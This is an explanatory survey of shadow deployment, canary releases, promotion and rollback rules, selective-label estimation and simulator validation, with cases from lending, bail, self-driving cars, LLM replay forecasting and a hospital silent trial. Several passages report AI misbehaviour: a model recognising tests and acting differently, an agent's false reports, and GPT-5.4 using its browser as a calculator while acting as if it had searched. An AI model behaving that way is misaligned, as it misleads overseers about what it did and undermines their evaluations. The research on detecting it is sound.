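A candidate is a system that the organisation may soon use, so its shadow run ends with a decision about whether to release it. For *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022), Shankar, Garcia and colleagues interviewed 18 engineers who maintained machine-learning models in fields such as banking, advertising and self-driving cars. One ran new ideas in shadow to see what difference they would make before anyone relied on them. Another used the results to convince product managers that a new model was worth releasing. A third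 used shadow runs to weed out ideas that would eventually fail, because a full release at that company could take several months.

A challenger stays in shadow indefinitely as a check on the primary system. If the primary system used to be right in half of the cases on which the two disagreed and is now right in only a third, it has become worse relative to the challenger. Harder cases are a less likely explanation because both systems faced the same ones. The challenger can also take over in an emergency. One of Shankar and colleagues' interviewees described a second model that replaced the main one if the main one's performance dropped while the second was still within its permitted range.

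Keeping a challenger roughly doubles the computing bill. In *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning*, Wu and Xu (2026) propose a cheaper approach for language models: sending only a sample of requests to a reference version after a new one has taken over. The challenger also needs retraining, or it goes out of date. But if the organisation retrains both systems on the same new data, they may start to make the same mistakes.

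### What a test on stored cases leaves out

People usually assemble test sets from finished records, which may contain information that didn't exist when the decision was due. An insurer's old claims might include the name of a fraud investigator, which staff fill in only after someone suspects fraud. A model that uses this field will do very well on old claims, but the field is always empty on new ones, so a shadow run exposes the problem on the first day.

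Live data may also arrive in a different form, for instance if a laboratory changes its units. Or the code that prepares live inputs may differ from the code that prepared the training data, a fault known as training–serving skew. Alenezi recommends using the same preparation code for both, which removes the cause of the skew. A shadow run is still useful for catching any faults that remain. *Harbormaster* (Sharma, 2026) describes a system for detecting suspicious ship movements in which a candidate must pass a test on stored data and then a shadow comparison. Sharma tested both steps in synthetic drills, but no trained model went through the process in real use, so the drills don't show how often a shadow run finds a fault that the earlier test missed.

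Even an identical model can answer differently in production. Servers often process many requests together, which changes the order of the arithmetic and hence the rounding. Wu and Xu gave a language model 500 questions, first one at a time and then in batches of 50. The most likely first token (a word or part of one) of the answer changed for 1% of the questions. An offline test that sends one question at a time would miss these changes and any delays that appear only under a real load.

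The mix of cases matters too. Almost half of the scans in the Stanford ensemble test contained a bleed, compared with fewer than one in ten in an emergency department. A shadow run automatically has the mix seen in practice, at least for the weeks it covers.

Another reason to use real inputs with language models is that a model may recognise a test and behave differently. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to tell tests from ordinary use. It classified at least 98.9% of the sessions in every group of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations.

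### Letting the new system affect people

A shadow run can't show how people respond to the new system. Shankar and colleagues give the example of recommender systems, where users can't click on recommendations they never see. Similarly, a shadow run can't show whether a doctor would ignore the rival detector's warnings or rely on them too much. To find out, the organisation has to let the new system make some real decisions, in a canary release or an A/B test.

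| | Shadow run | Canary release | A/B test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets the new system's decisions | Nobody | A small group at first, then more | A randomly chosen group |
| What the organisation compares | Both systems' answers to the same cases | The new system's results with the old one's, on different cases | Outcomes in two randomly chosen groups |
| What it is best at finding | Differences in accuracy, faults in live data | Serious faults that appear only in use | Effects on what people do |
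| Harm if the new system is bad | None, if the side effects are blocked | Limited to the small group | Lasts until the test ends |

One interviewee launched a chatbot by very slowly raising its share of the traffic. When colleagues noticed an odd suggestion, the team considered adding a rule to filter it out. Another interviewee worked at a company that fully released a model if a test showed a statistically significant rise in the share of people who subscribed. A shadow run could not have measured that rise, because the new model would not have affected anyone.

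A small canary catches frequent faults but is slow to find rare ones. If a company makes 10,000 decisions a day and gives 1% of them to the new system, a serious error that occurs once in 1,000 decisions will turn up about once every ten days. In shadow, the same system would process all 10,000 cases and make about ten such errors a day, with no harm to anyone. It makes sense to run the shadow test first, as most staged procedures do.

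### Is the candidate really better?

Suppose a candidate and a primary system have both processed 10,000 yes-or-no cases, and experts have determined the true answers.

| | Candidate right | Candidate wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Primary system right | 9,740 | 60 |
| Primary system wrong | 90 | 110 |

The primary system made 200 errors (2.0%) and the candidate 170 (1.7%). To find out whether chance could explain the difference, we can ignore the 9,850 cases on which both were right or both were wrong, because they favour neither system. That leaves 150. If the two systems were equally good, each of these cases would be like the toss of a fair coin, and we would expect about 75 to go each way. McNemar's test measures how far the actual split is from an even one:

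χ² = (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*) = (90 − 60)² / (90 + 60) = 6.0.

Here *b* is the number of cases that only the primary system got wrong, and *c* is the number that only the candidate got wrong. A value of 6.0 corresponds to a *p*-value of about 0.014, so two equally good systems would produce a split at least this uneven about 1.4% of the time. The candidate is probably better, but the improvement could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.06 to 0.54 percentage points.

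Running both systems on the same cases makes the comparison much more sensitive. If each system had processed its own random set of 10,000 cases, with the same error rates of 2.0% and 1.7%, the *p*-value would have been about 0.12, which most people would consider inconclusive. This sensitivity is an advantage of shadow deployment over an A/B test, in which each case goes to only one system.

The test assumes that the cases are independent. If 40 of the 90 errors came from one faulty scanner, the evidence would be weaker than the *p*-value suggests. The test also assumes that the organisation chose the number of cases beforehand. A team that checks the result every morning and stops as soon as *p* falls below 0.05 will often find a difference that doesn't exist.

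The test also doesn't measure how harmful each error is. The candidate corrects 90 of the primary system's errors but introduces 60 new ones, so the gain disappears if a new error does 1.5 times as much harm as an old one. New errors could well be worse, because staff who have used the old system for years may know where it tends to fail and compensate for it.

#### Labelling only the disagreements

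On a yes-or-no task, McNemar's test uses only the cases on which the systems gave different answers, so experts need to label just those 150 cases instead of all 10,000. They should do so without knowing which system gave which answer, so that their hopes for the candidate don't affect their judgement.

The organisation learns from this that the candidate made 30 fewer errors, but it does not find the 110 errors that both systems made. The disagreements would look the same whether the error count fell from 200 to 170 or from 1,000 to 970. To find out whether either system is good enough to use, the organisation also needs labels for a random sample of the cases where the systems agreed, as it does when measuring a catch rate.

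Disagreement is harder to define when systems write text. Two summaries of the same medical file will almost always differ in wording, so somebody has to decide which differences matter. A language model can sort them cheaply, but it may miss the errors it would have made itself.

#### When no serious error has appeared

A shadow run may produce no serious error at all, which is encouraging but doesn't prove that such errors never happen. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives

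*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 3,000 cases without a serious error, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.1% at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, a system that makes a million decisions a year would make 1,000 serious errors. Lowering the limit to 0.01% takes 30,000 cases without a serious error.

The relevant cases are those in which the system could have made the error. In the Danish study, three months of scans included 63 with a bleed. If a rival product had found all 63, its true miss rate could still have been nearly 5%. The rule also assumes that somebody would have noticed a serious error, even one that both systems made.

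Most shadow runs cover too few cases to reveal very rare failures. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear among 1 million. The chance of seeing it at least once is about 10%. Developers have to look for such failures with tests designed to provoke them.

### Rules for promotion and rollback

Ten of Shankar and colleagues' 18 interviewees described releasing models in several stages. Companies had between one and four stages and used different names for them. The rules for passing a stage were often less clear than the stages themselves. At one company, every engineer working on a model had a slightly different copy of the evaluation program. Another interviewee said no one knew how to set alarm thresholds.

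Researchers tried to make these rules explicit in papers from 2026. Wu and Xu propose four stages for any change to a language model or the software that runs it: a test on stored prompts, a shadow run, a canary release and full promotion. Before the first stage, the organisation sets limits on how far the new version may differ from a reference version, and on measures such as speed and memory use. Breaking a minor limit is only logged. A more serious breach halts the promotion or sends the affected kind of request to a safer configuration, and the most serious breaches trigger a return to the reference version.

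During the canary, a health score summarises the recent measurements:

health = 1 − the largest value of (measured amount / limit).

If the limit for a response is 400 milliseconds and the new version takes 360, the ratio is 0.9. If the version is allowed to differ from the reference on 2% of requests and differs on 1.5%, the ratio is 0.75. The health score is 1 minus the larger ratio, here 0.1, so good speed can't make up for too many changed answers. A score below 0 means the version has broken at least one limit. The new version takes over all traffic if its score stays above a threshold for the whole canary period. Otherwise, the old one returns.

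The limits apply separately to different kinds of request, and Wu and Xu's results show why this matters. One way of running their model changed the first token on 1.8% of the 500 questions, but all the changes fell on 39 questions for which the model had been nearly undecided, a rate of 23% within that group. If undecided cases include dangerous requests that a model might either refuse or help with, the overall average would hide a serious problem. However, these results come from stored questions on a single processor, not from a live release.

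Sharma uses a burn-rate check to guard each canary step. The operator first decides how many failures are acceptable, for example 0.1% of requests in a month. The burn rate is the actual failure rate divided by this acceptable rate. If 1% of requests fail, the burn rate is 10, and the month's allowance is gone in three days. The check measures the burn rate over more than one time window, which helps to separate a lasting problem from a brief disturbance.

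Rollback works best if the old version is still sound and the new one is to blame, but neither is certain when conditions are changing. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) points out that a change in the data may corrupt the model retrained in response to it. The versions are also compared during the shift, so a different week might favour the other version. The paper therefore treats the length of the comparison and the margin for rollback as settings to test by experiment. Alenezi adds that restoring an old model may mean restoring the data-preparation steps it depends on, since nobody has tested the old model with the new inputs.

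People who build a system usually want it to pass, and may interpret unclear results in its favour. The independent researcher Wei Wu (2026), in *Mechanizing the User's Eye*, guarded against this by writing down the criteria for promotion before reading the shadow data. The shadow system checked for plausible but false reports from a small AI agent. On its first live run, it repeatedly flagged something harmless, and Wu fixed the fault. The next 26 days in shadow were clean, so the checker went into active use.

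The checker flagged nothing in the next 12 days of observation. Its flag precision was therefore 0/0, which Wu rightly reports as undefined rather than as a success, especially since the checker had recognised all six known kinds of failure in earlier tests but none of four new kinds. During development, its connection to the live system had also once done nothing, without any warning. A team that sees no flags should therefore feed the checker a known error from time to time to confirm that it still works.

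Nobody knows how much these procedures help. Alenezi finds that the research on releasing AI systems consists mostly of reviews, interviews and reports from single organisations, and includes few comparable experiments. Nobody seems to have measured what share of bad releases a shadow stage prevents.

### When the system is an agent

An agent's action often changes what it sees next, because it reads the result of one command before choosing another, whereas a bleed detector's answer doesn't change the next scan. Suppose a candidate agent chooses a different action from the primary agent at 5% of steps. The chance that they are still on the same path after 20 steps is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. From the first difference onwards, the primary agent's records no longer show what the candidate would have seen.

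Repeated runs of agent sessions diverge a lot. *Validation-driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* (2026) compared recorded sessions with fresh runs by live agents. The 95th percentile of input size, which only the largest 5% of inputs exceed, differed between the two by a factor of up to 4.98. In a replay that preserved the recorded sessions, it differed by a factor of at most 1.18. These figures describe the load on the servers and don't show whether the agents' decisions got better or worse.

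One way around the problem is to compare the agents one step at a time. At each step, the candidate receives everything the primary agent has seen so far and states what it would do next, and the software records this without carrying it out. This is safe and keeps both agents on the same cases. But the candidate never faces the results of its own choices, so a small mistake will look minor even if it would have led to disaster ten steps later.

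The other way is to let the candidate complete the whole task with imitation tools. The digital bank Nubank tests customer-service agents this way before trying them on customers, according to *Screen Before You Serve* (2026). Tools that would change something return invented responses in the same format as the real ones. Running 100 simulated sessions takes less than ten minutes and has exposed faults such as failed tool calls. Most of the engineering work went into connecting the agent to the imitation tools and keeping those tools up to date. Robots need a similar arrangement because two systems can't control one arm at the same time, so *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) runs the shadow system in a parallel simulator.

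Published error rates for an agent running in shadow on live work are hard to find. In Wei Wu's study, the agent was live and only its checker was in shadow. The closest large study is by Williams and colleagues, who replayed past ChatGPT conversations up to a certain message and had a new model write the next reply. They used the results to forecast how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour would occur after release. When a rate later changed by a factor of at least 1.5, they had predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. But for GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming the rates would stay the same.

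Their worst forecast was for how often GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. The researchers attribute most of this error to differences between the replay and the real environment. Without those differences, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. A live shadow run would avoid some of these differences by using the production software, but it would still need simulated tools for any action that changes the outside world.

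Williams and colleagues also built better simulated tools and tested them on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used the company's coding agent, Codex. A language model generated the tools' responses and could consult the original session, a copy of the code from that time, past tool responses and read-only network services. A second model was then shown a real and a simulated session and asked to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these resources and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, which is close to guessing. However, both models were versions of GPT-5.4, so they may have overlooked the same unrealistic details. A human judge or a model from another developer would provide a stricter test.

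Controls on agents are easier to run in shadow than the agents themselves. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a company gateway that first applies new usage limits without enforcing them, and shows staff and administrators how much of each limit they would have used. This reveals how much work a limit would interrupt, but not how people or agents would change their behaviour once the gateway started refusing requests.

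Eventually an agent has to act for real. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends that when a feature directly influences what users do, organisations release it to a limited group and decide in advance what would make them stop. For agents, *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) suggests automatic rollback after a data leak or an unusual pattern of tool use. Rollback restores the previous agent, but it doesn't recall an email or recover a deleted file, so a canary release of an agent should begin with actions that somebody can undo.

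## Simulating the consequences of decisions that were not taken

Suppose a bank runs a new lending model in shadow, and the model would approve an applicant whom the live model refuses. The log records the disagreement but can't show whether the applicant would have repaid. A hospital testing a bleed detector doesn't have this problem, because the software's output doesn't change whether a scan contains a bleed. Decisions about loans, bail and driving are harder to check because they affect what happens next.

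The bank could estimate the missing results by giving extra weight to similar applicants who got a loan. In other fields, an organisation can replay logged cases through the second system, or use a simulator that continues from the moment the two systems' decisions differ. All these methods depend on assumptions about events that nobody observed.

### Missing outcomes and changed behaviour

Lakkaraju and colleagues named the selective labels problem in a 2017 paper on bail. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains how it arises in bail decisions. A judge decides whether to set bail and how much, and the defendant then pays or stays in jail. Only people who go free can miss their court date or commit another offence, so the court has no data on how the others would have behaved if released.

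Judges try to release the people who pose the least risk, so the outcomes observed among released defendants are better than they would be if everyone were released. Adjusting for the facts in the file may not remove this bias, because two people with identical records can differ in ways that affect both the decision and the outcome. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) points out that judges may react to something the file doesn't mention, and that loan applicants may turn down an offer for reasons the bank never learns.

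Even an observed outcome can be misleading, because people respond to the live decision. A defendant may come to court because she would lose her bail money if she didn't. Her attendance doesn't show whether she would have come if she had been released without bail, as a shadow system might have recommended. A borrower may default because the live model judged her risky and the bank charged her a high interest rate, and her default then makes the model look right.

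Feedback effects can build up over time. A bank that retrains its model on past loans has no repayment data for the people it refused, so the next model may wrongly refuse similar people. A new policy can also change who applies, which no study of past applicants will show.

### Reweighting cases that got the other decision

A bank can collect some of the missing outcomes by approving a small random share of the applicants its model refuses. Suppose the model refuses 10,000 people, the bank lends to 5% of them anyway, and 40 of those 500 default. Each of the 500 represents 20 refused applicants, so the bank can estimate that 800 people (8%) would have defaulted if it had approved all 10,000.

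Statisticians call this an inverse-propensity estimate. The general formula is

estimated total = Σ *y*ᵢ / *p*ᵢ,

where the sum covers everyone who got the decision of interest, here approval. The outcome *y*ᵢ is 1 if borrower *i* defaulted and 0 if not, and the propensity *p*ᵢ is the probability that this person had of getting a loan. With *p* = 0.05 for everyone, the formula gives 40 / 0.05 = 800.

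The weights make more of a difference when the probabilities vary. A cautious bank might take more chances on people who only just missed the cut-off:

| Refused applicants | Number | Share approved at random | Loans | Defaults | Estimated defaults if all were approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the cut-off | 4,000 | 10% | 400 | 20 | 20 / 0.10 = 200 |
| Far below it | 6,000 | 2% | 120 | 12 | 12 / 0.02 = 600 |
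| Total | 10,000 | | 520 | 32 | 800 |

Without weights, the bank would calculate a default rate of 32 / 520, or 6.2%, which is too low because most of the loans went to the safer group. The weighted estimate corrects this, but each default in the riskier group counts as 50, so two more or two fewer such defaults would change the estimated total by 100.

Even the simpler design gives only a rough estimate. If 40 of 500 borrowers default, the number of defaults among all 10,000 could plausibly be from about 590 to 1,070. Judging a challenger model is harder because it wouldn't approve everyone. If it would approve 2,000 of the 10,000, only about 100 of the 500 test loans would go to people in that group. If 3 of those borrowers defaulted, the estimated default rate would be 3%, but the true rate could be from about 1% to 8.5%. The bank can narrow the range by making more test loans, but more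 borrowers would then default.

#### When the live system never tries the other action

Many decision systems refuse everyone below a fixed cut-off. Their propensity for approval is then zero, and there are no outcomes to reweight. Suppose a bank approves 90,000 of 100,000 applicants, and 2,700 of them default. If it had approved everyone, the default rate could have been anywhere from 2.7%, if all the refused applicants had repaid, to 12.7%, if none had. The bank's records can't narrow this range without further assumptions.

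*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) sets out two assumptions that allow a single estimate. First, every kind of case must have had a real chance of getting the decision that reveals the outcome. Second, among cases with the same recorded facts, the decision must be unrelated to what the outcome would have been. The second assumption can fail when a judge has information that the algorithm lacks, and the paper derives ranges for some of these situations.

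A bank that approves applicants by lottery satisfies both assumptions by design. Researchers who study judges' past decisions can't confirm the second assumption from court records, because the records lack the outcomes that would reveal a hidden difference.

The first assumption can fail for legal reasons, since some defendants are not eligible for bail. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) therefore proposes using the experts' agreement as evidence of the missing outcomes. If judges consistently refuse to release a certain kind of defendant, the method assumes that such defendants would have reoffended. This supplies the missing outcomes, but it also treats any mistake the judges share as correct. The method therefore cannot show whether a shadow system is right to disagree with all of them.

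*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes another method, contraction, which uses the fact that some judges are more lenient than others. Courts often assign defendants to judges almost at random. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict one releases 70 of 100. Researchers let an algorithm pick the 20 riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 and count them as jailed. They know what the other 70 did after release, so they can compare them with the strict judge's 70.

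Bail research from 2017 used this method and found that algorithms could do better than some judges at reducing reoffending. The comparison is fair only if both judges see similar defendants, which researchers can partly check by comparing the defendants' files. The method also can't test an algorithm that would release any of the 10 people whom even the lenient judge jailed.

When an agent takes many steps, reweighting has few usable sessions to draw on. If the live agent has a 50% chance of choosing the candidate's action at each of 20 steps, only about one session in a million will match the candidate's actions at every step.

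### Replaying logged cases through another system

An insurer can run last year's claims through a new model without losing any information if it saved what was known at the time and later learned the right answers. Conversations are harder to replay because each message responds to the one before. When Williams and colleagues replayed ChatGPT conversations, the unreleased model wrote only the next reply, so the replay showed what the model would write but not how the user would respond. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve forecasts of the model's behavior.

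The forecasts depend on the assumption that people will use the new model much as they used the old one. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) warns that this assumption may fail after a major product change or the release of a new tool. Williams and colleagues tested it by having GPT-5.4 reply to conversations from GPT-5.2's time and from its own. Any difference between the two sets of replies came from the change in conversations or from chance.

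They also compared GPT-5.4's replayed replies with its real ones from the same period, and so traced the largest errors to the replay environment. This is encouraging because engineers can improve that environment more easily than they can predict what users will do. But GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 are similar products, and a bigger change might alter people's behaviour more.

#### How closely the forecasts matched behaviour after release

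Across three releases, the forecasts by Williams and colleagues had a correlation of 0.91 with the actual rates on a logarithmic scale. Such a correlation can be high simply because some kinds of misbehaviour are far more common than others, so the typical error is more informative. According to OpenAI, the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate were 10 in 100,000, such a forecast might be 15 or about 7. The worst errors were roughly ten times larger.

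The GPT-5.4 forecasts were the only ones the researchers made before seeing the real rates, and even those benefited from a software change made after the model's release. Replay's forecasts were closer to the real rates than an assumption of no change for 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the 9 whose rates changed less. Nobody knows before a release which rates will change, so a predicted rise is a reason to investigate but may be a false alarm.

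OpenAI's usual alternative to replay is a set of difficult prompts that provoked misbehaviour in the past. Where the researchers could compare the two methods, replay correctly predicted the direction of large changes 92% of the time, while the difficult prompts did so 54% of the time, little better than chance.

The same language model, GPT-5 Thinking, labelled the replies before and after release. If it misses some kind of deception, both rates will be too low and the forecast will still look accurate. The match between the two rates therefore supports the claim that replay can forecast what GPT-5 Thinking will label as misbehaviour, but someone has to check separately whether it detects the real misbehaviour. OpenAI also says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages.

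Outside auditors usually can't see private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the replay with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. Replaying the public conversations still correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less in 64% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. An organisation that buys a language model could replay its own logs instead, which should resemble its future use more closely than WildChat does.

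### Simulators that continue after the systems diverge

When driving software brakes, it changes what the car's cameras record a second later. A recording from a car that kept going doesn't contain those images, so engineers need a simulator to supply them. They also need to predict how other drivers would have reacted.

#### Early work in cars

The engineers Walther Wachenfeld and Hermann Winner proposed testing driving software virtually in ordinary cars, a method they called Virtual Assessment of Automation in Field Operation. *Silent Testing for Safety Validation of Automated Driving in Field Operation* (Wang, 2021) developed the idea further. A person or an older automated system drives the real car. The new software receives the real car's sensor data but controls only a virtual car, so it adds no risk on the road.

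Simulation becomes difficult once the virtual car acts differently from the real one. If it brakes earlier and ends up 10 metres behind the real car, an obstacle 30 metres ahead of the real car is 40 metres ahead of the virtual one. Wang recalculates the positions of objects in this way, but the recalculation can't add a cyclist whom the real car's sensors never detected. The longer the two cars drive differently, the less the real sensor data covers the virtual car's surroundings. The design therefore controls how long each virtual car exists and how often a new one starts.

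In October 2016 Tesla announced a similar idea for its customers' cars. The software would run in "shadow mode" and collect data on when it might have avoided or caused an accident, according to *Tesla to build self-driving tech into all cars* (Chapman, 2016). In a later letter quoted by Automotive Testing Technology International, Tesla explained that it compares features running in the background with Autopilot and with human drivers. This comparison can cover a very large number of miles, but it directly records only that the software would have acted differently. Tesla has to estimate whether the difference would have prevented a crash.

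#### What if the test driver had not taken over?

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, published early and unusually detailed estimates of this kind in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020). The paper covers 6.1 million miles driven in 2019 with a trained operator behind the wheel, plus 65,000 driverless miles. Operators sometimes took control to avoid a possible collision, so counting only actual crashes would have made the software look safer than it was.

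Each time an operator took over, Waymo gave its software the car's last position and speed and the recorded sensor data, and simulated what the car would have done if the software had kept driving. If the car's simulated path crossed the recorded path of another road user, Waymo replaced the recorded path with a model of how people brake and swerve. For example, suppose the software would have slowed for a pedestrian, but the operator took over and kept going. The driver behind had no reason to brake, so replaying that driver's recorded path would produce a false collision.

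More than 99.9% of takeovers led to no simulated contact. The rest changed the picture considerably:

| Type of contact | Actual | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 14 | 2 |
| Angled, mostly with a turning or crossing vehicle | 1 | 14 |
| Sideswipe between vehicles going the same way | 1 | 9 |
| Other | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 18 | 29 |

Test drivers can often avoid a turning car but can do little about someone who hits them from behind, which probably explains the difference. Without the simulations, Waymo would have counted one angled contact instead of 15. Five of the eight most severe events also happened only in simulation.

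The main assumption is that the model of human reactions is right. The model gives every driver in the same situation the same response, but real drivers react at different speeds, and a small delay can decide whether two cars touch. Schwall and colleagues based the model on recordings of real collisions and near-collisions, but they call the simulations "informative, but not definitive". They can't test an individual result because the operator prevented the event that would confirm it. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) therefore holds that neither simulation nor actual driving is enough on its own to judge whether the software is ready.

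#### Replaying fatal crashes

*Replaying real life* (2021) describes how Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes that happened in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017 and simulated its software in them. The company left out crashes its cars would not have encountered. In two-vehicle crashes, the software took each role in turn, for a total of 91 simulations.

According to Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *Waymo suggests its self driving cars could have prevented fatal crashes*, Waymo's software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it. When it had to respond to someone else's mistake, it avoided 82% of the crashes and made another 10% less severe. It made no difference in the other 8%.

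The results for the responding role are more informative, because a car that obeys the speed limit and stops at red lights will avoid starting many crashes. But the selection of cases favours the software, because all of them are crashes that human drivers had, so the test can't reveal a new kind of crash that only the software would cause. Like the takeover results, these figures come from Waymo itself and describe software that is now several years old.

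### How well driving simulators match the road

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) explains that if a simulator is more forgiving than reality, dangerous software passes. If it is unrealistic in other ways, it may report failures that would never happen on the road, and engineers waste time on them.

The preliminary experiments in *Cam2Sim* (2026) show that an engineer who relies on a standard simulator can blame the driving software for a failure caused by the simulator's unrealistic images. The same software drove a route in the real world and in two simulators. In a standard simulator, it failed to complete the route every time. It completed every run when the artificial camera images were replaced with more realistic ones reconstructed from real scenes.

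*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) found the opposite problem in world models, which are neural networks that generate video of what might happen next. The researchers gave three of these models scenes from half a second before real collisions. Vista generated a collision in only 9% of its predicted futures, and GEM in 12%. The third model, which was trained on accident videos, did so in 86%. If a company tested its driving software with Vista or GEM, the software could drive towards a crash that the simulator would not show.

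Training on accidents could make a model predict too many collisions, so the researchers also tested the models on uneventful scenes. The third model generated a collision in 8% of futures for clips that looked like its training videos, compared with 2% for the other two. On a standard set of ordinary driving, none of the models exceeded 1%. Even a 1% rate would produce many false alarms in everyday driving, however. If one scene in 1,000 were about to end in a crash, the third model would predict about 12 collisions for every real one it got right.

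#### Comparing decisions is not enough

Simulators are expensive to run. A cheaper test scores driving software by how closely its planned path matches the one a human driver took. Engineers call this an open-loop test, because the plan doesn't affect the software's next input. In a closed-loop test, the software's actions change the scene. Tesla's shadow mode, as the company describes it, is open-loop.

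*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared open-loop and closed-loop tests of seven driving methods. The distance between the planned and recorded paths did not correlate with closed-loop driving scores. Another open-loop measure, the car's progress along its route, predicted closed-loop success better. In a 2023 competition, the method that came first in the open-loop test did poorly in the closed-loop one. The sample of seven methods is small and the closed-loop scores came from a simulator, but the results suggest that a count of disagreements with human drivers is a poor measure of how well a shadow system would drive.

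#### Checking a simulator against real drives

*Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) used a world model to generate camera images for a closed-loop test and first checked whether the images themselves caused failures. For frames from real drives, the driving software made the same stop-or-go decision with generated images as with the originals 99.0% of the time. The points it planned to reach in four seconds differed by a median of 15 cm.

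This check covers places where the real camera had been, so it is weaker evidence about the images the model must generate once the software takes another path. Other road users followed their recorded paths in these simulations, without reacting to the software. Each simulation started just 1.2 seconds before the event, which leaves less time for the missing reactions to matter, but a simulated driver will still hit the car in cases where a real driver would have braked.

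Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, don't rely on a simulator being accurate. They measure how well its results track real ones, and use it only as far as it does. Their method needs some real drives, a simulation of each of them and many further simulations. The estimate is

real average + β × (average of the further simulations − average of the paired simulations).

If the paired simulations happened to be easier than the rest, the real drives probably were too, and the second term corrects for this. The factor β depends on how closely the simulated and real results are correlated. If they are uncorrelated, β is close to zero and the simulations hardly affect the estimate.

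The NVIDIA researchers tested this on two everyday measures, the distance to the nearest vehicle and the distance from the centre of the lane. The correlation between simulated and real results was above 0.9 for both. For the distance to other vehicles at intersections, 138 real drives combined with 781 further simulations gave an estimate as precise as 807 real drives alone would have. With a four-legged walking robot, the correlation was only 0.07, and the simulations were practically useless until the researchers trained another model to relate their results to real ones.

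The driving result is impressive, but the same driving software produced both the real and the simulated drives, so the simulated car could stay close to the recording. A rival system that makes different decisions would depend far more on the simulator, and its results might match real driving less well. Luo and colleagues also estimate only averages, which they point out may not capture rare, dangerous events.

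#### Does the simulator give the right verdict?

Much of the research doesn't ask whether simulated and real tests produce the same verdict. Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies of the gap between simulation and reality. About three quarters tried to reduce it, mostly by making traffic scenes or sensor data more realistic. Only 61 measured more than one relevant factor, such as sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle movement and safety outcomes. Even measuring several doesn't show which differences would change a test's verdict. In a survey of people who work on these systems for *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (2025), about half of the follow-up responses included the concern that simulators may fail to capture real conditions such as changing light or noisy sensors.

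*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises the real crash record that Waymo's driverless cars have since produced. Over 7.1 million miles, they had 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury than expected from human benchmarks. A later study of 56.7 million miles found that the largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at intersections.

This record is consistent with the optimistic results of Waymo's simulations, but it doesn't test them, because the software and the roads have changed since then. It also provides little evidence about fatal crashes, which are so rare that a comparison with human drivers takes hundreds of millions of kilometres. The record covers 56.7 million miles, or about 91 million kilometres. In a proper test, similar to OpenAI's, a company would forecast the crash rate of one software version before release and then compare the forecast with that version's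 record on the road.

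## What silent trials in hospitals and public services have found

A medical model is often easier to check in a silent trial than driving software is, because its hidden predictions don't change the patient's condition. Researchers at three hospitals have compared models' accuracy in a silent trial with their accuracy on stored records.

### A kidney model that marked every scan

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes such a test at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto. The model analyses ultrasound images of infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney caused by poor drainage of urine. The condition often resolves without treatment, but some children have a blockage that needs surgery. Doctors usually monitor children with hydronephrosis by ultrasound every few months for several years, and some of the children also have tests that involve radiation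 and a catheter. If a model could recognise the blockages early, many children without one could avoid those tests.

The model had an AUC of 0.90 on stored images, meaning it ranked a blocked kidney above an unblocked one 90% of the time. From August to December 2020, researchers ran it on 523 kidney scans from 150 children during clinic visits. The AUC fell to 0.50, no better than chance. At the researchers' chosen cut-off, the model marked all 523 scans as blocked, 387 of them wrongly.

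The researchers suspected three causes. The new patients were younger, averaging 35 weeks old rather than 61. A slightly larger share of the blocked kidneys were on the right, 42% rather than 36%. The original images were processed JPEG files, while the new ones were PNG files. The researchers tried several corrections on the same scans.

| Version of the model | AUC in the first silent trial |
|---|---|
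| Original | 0.50 |
| With the child's age and the side of the kidney as extra inputs | 0.51 |
| The same, with age set to zero | 0.57 |
| The same, with side set to zero | 0.54 |
| With age and side, after saving the new images as JPEG files | 0.85 |
| Images only, after saving them as JPEG files | 0.84 |

The file format evidently caused most of the loss, although the paper's abstract lists all three causes without ranking them. JPEG compression discards fine detail, and a network trained only on compressed images may depend on the traces compression leaves.

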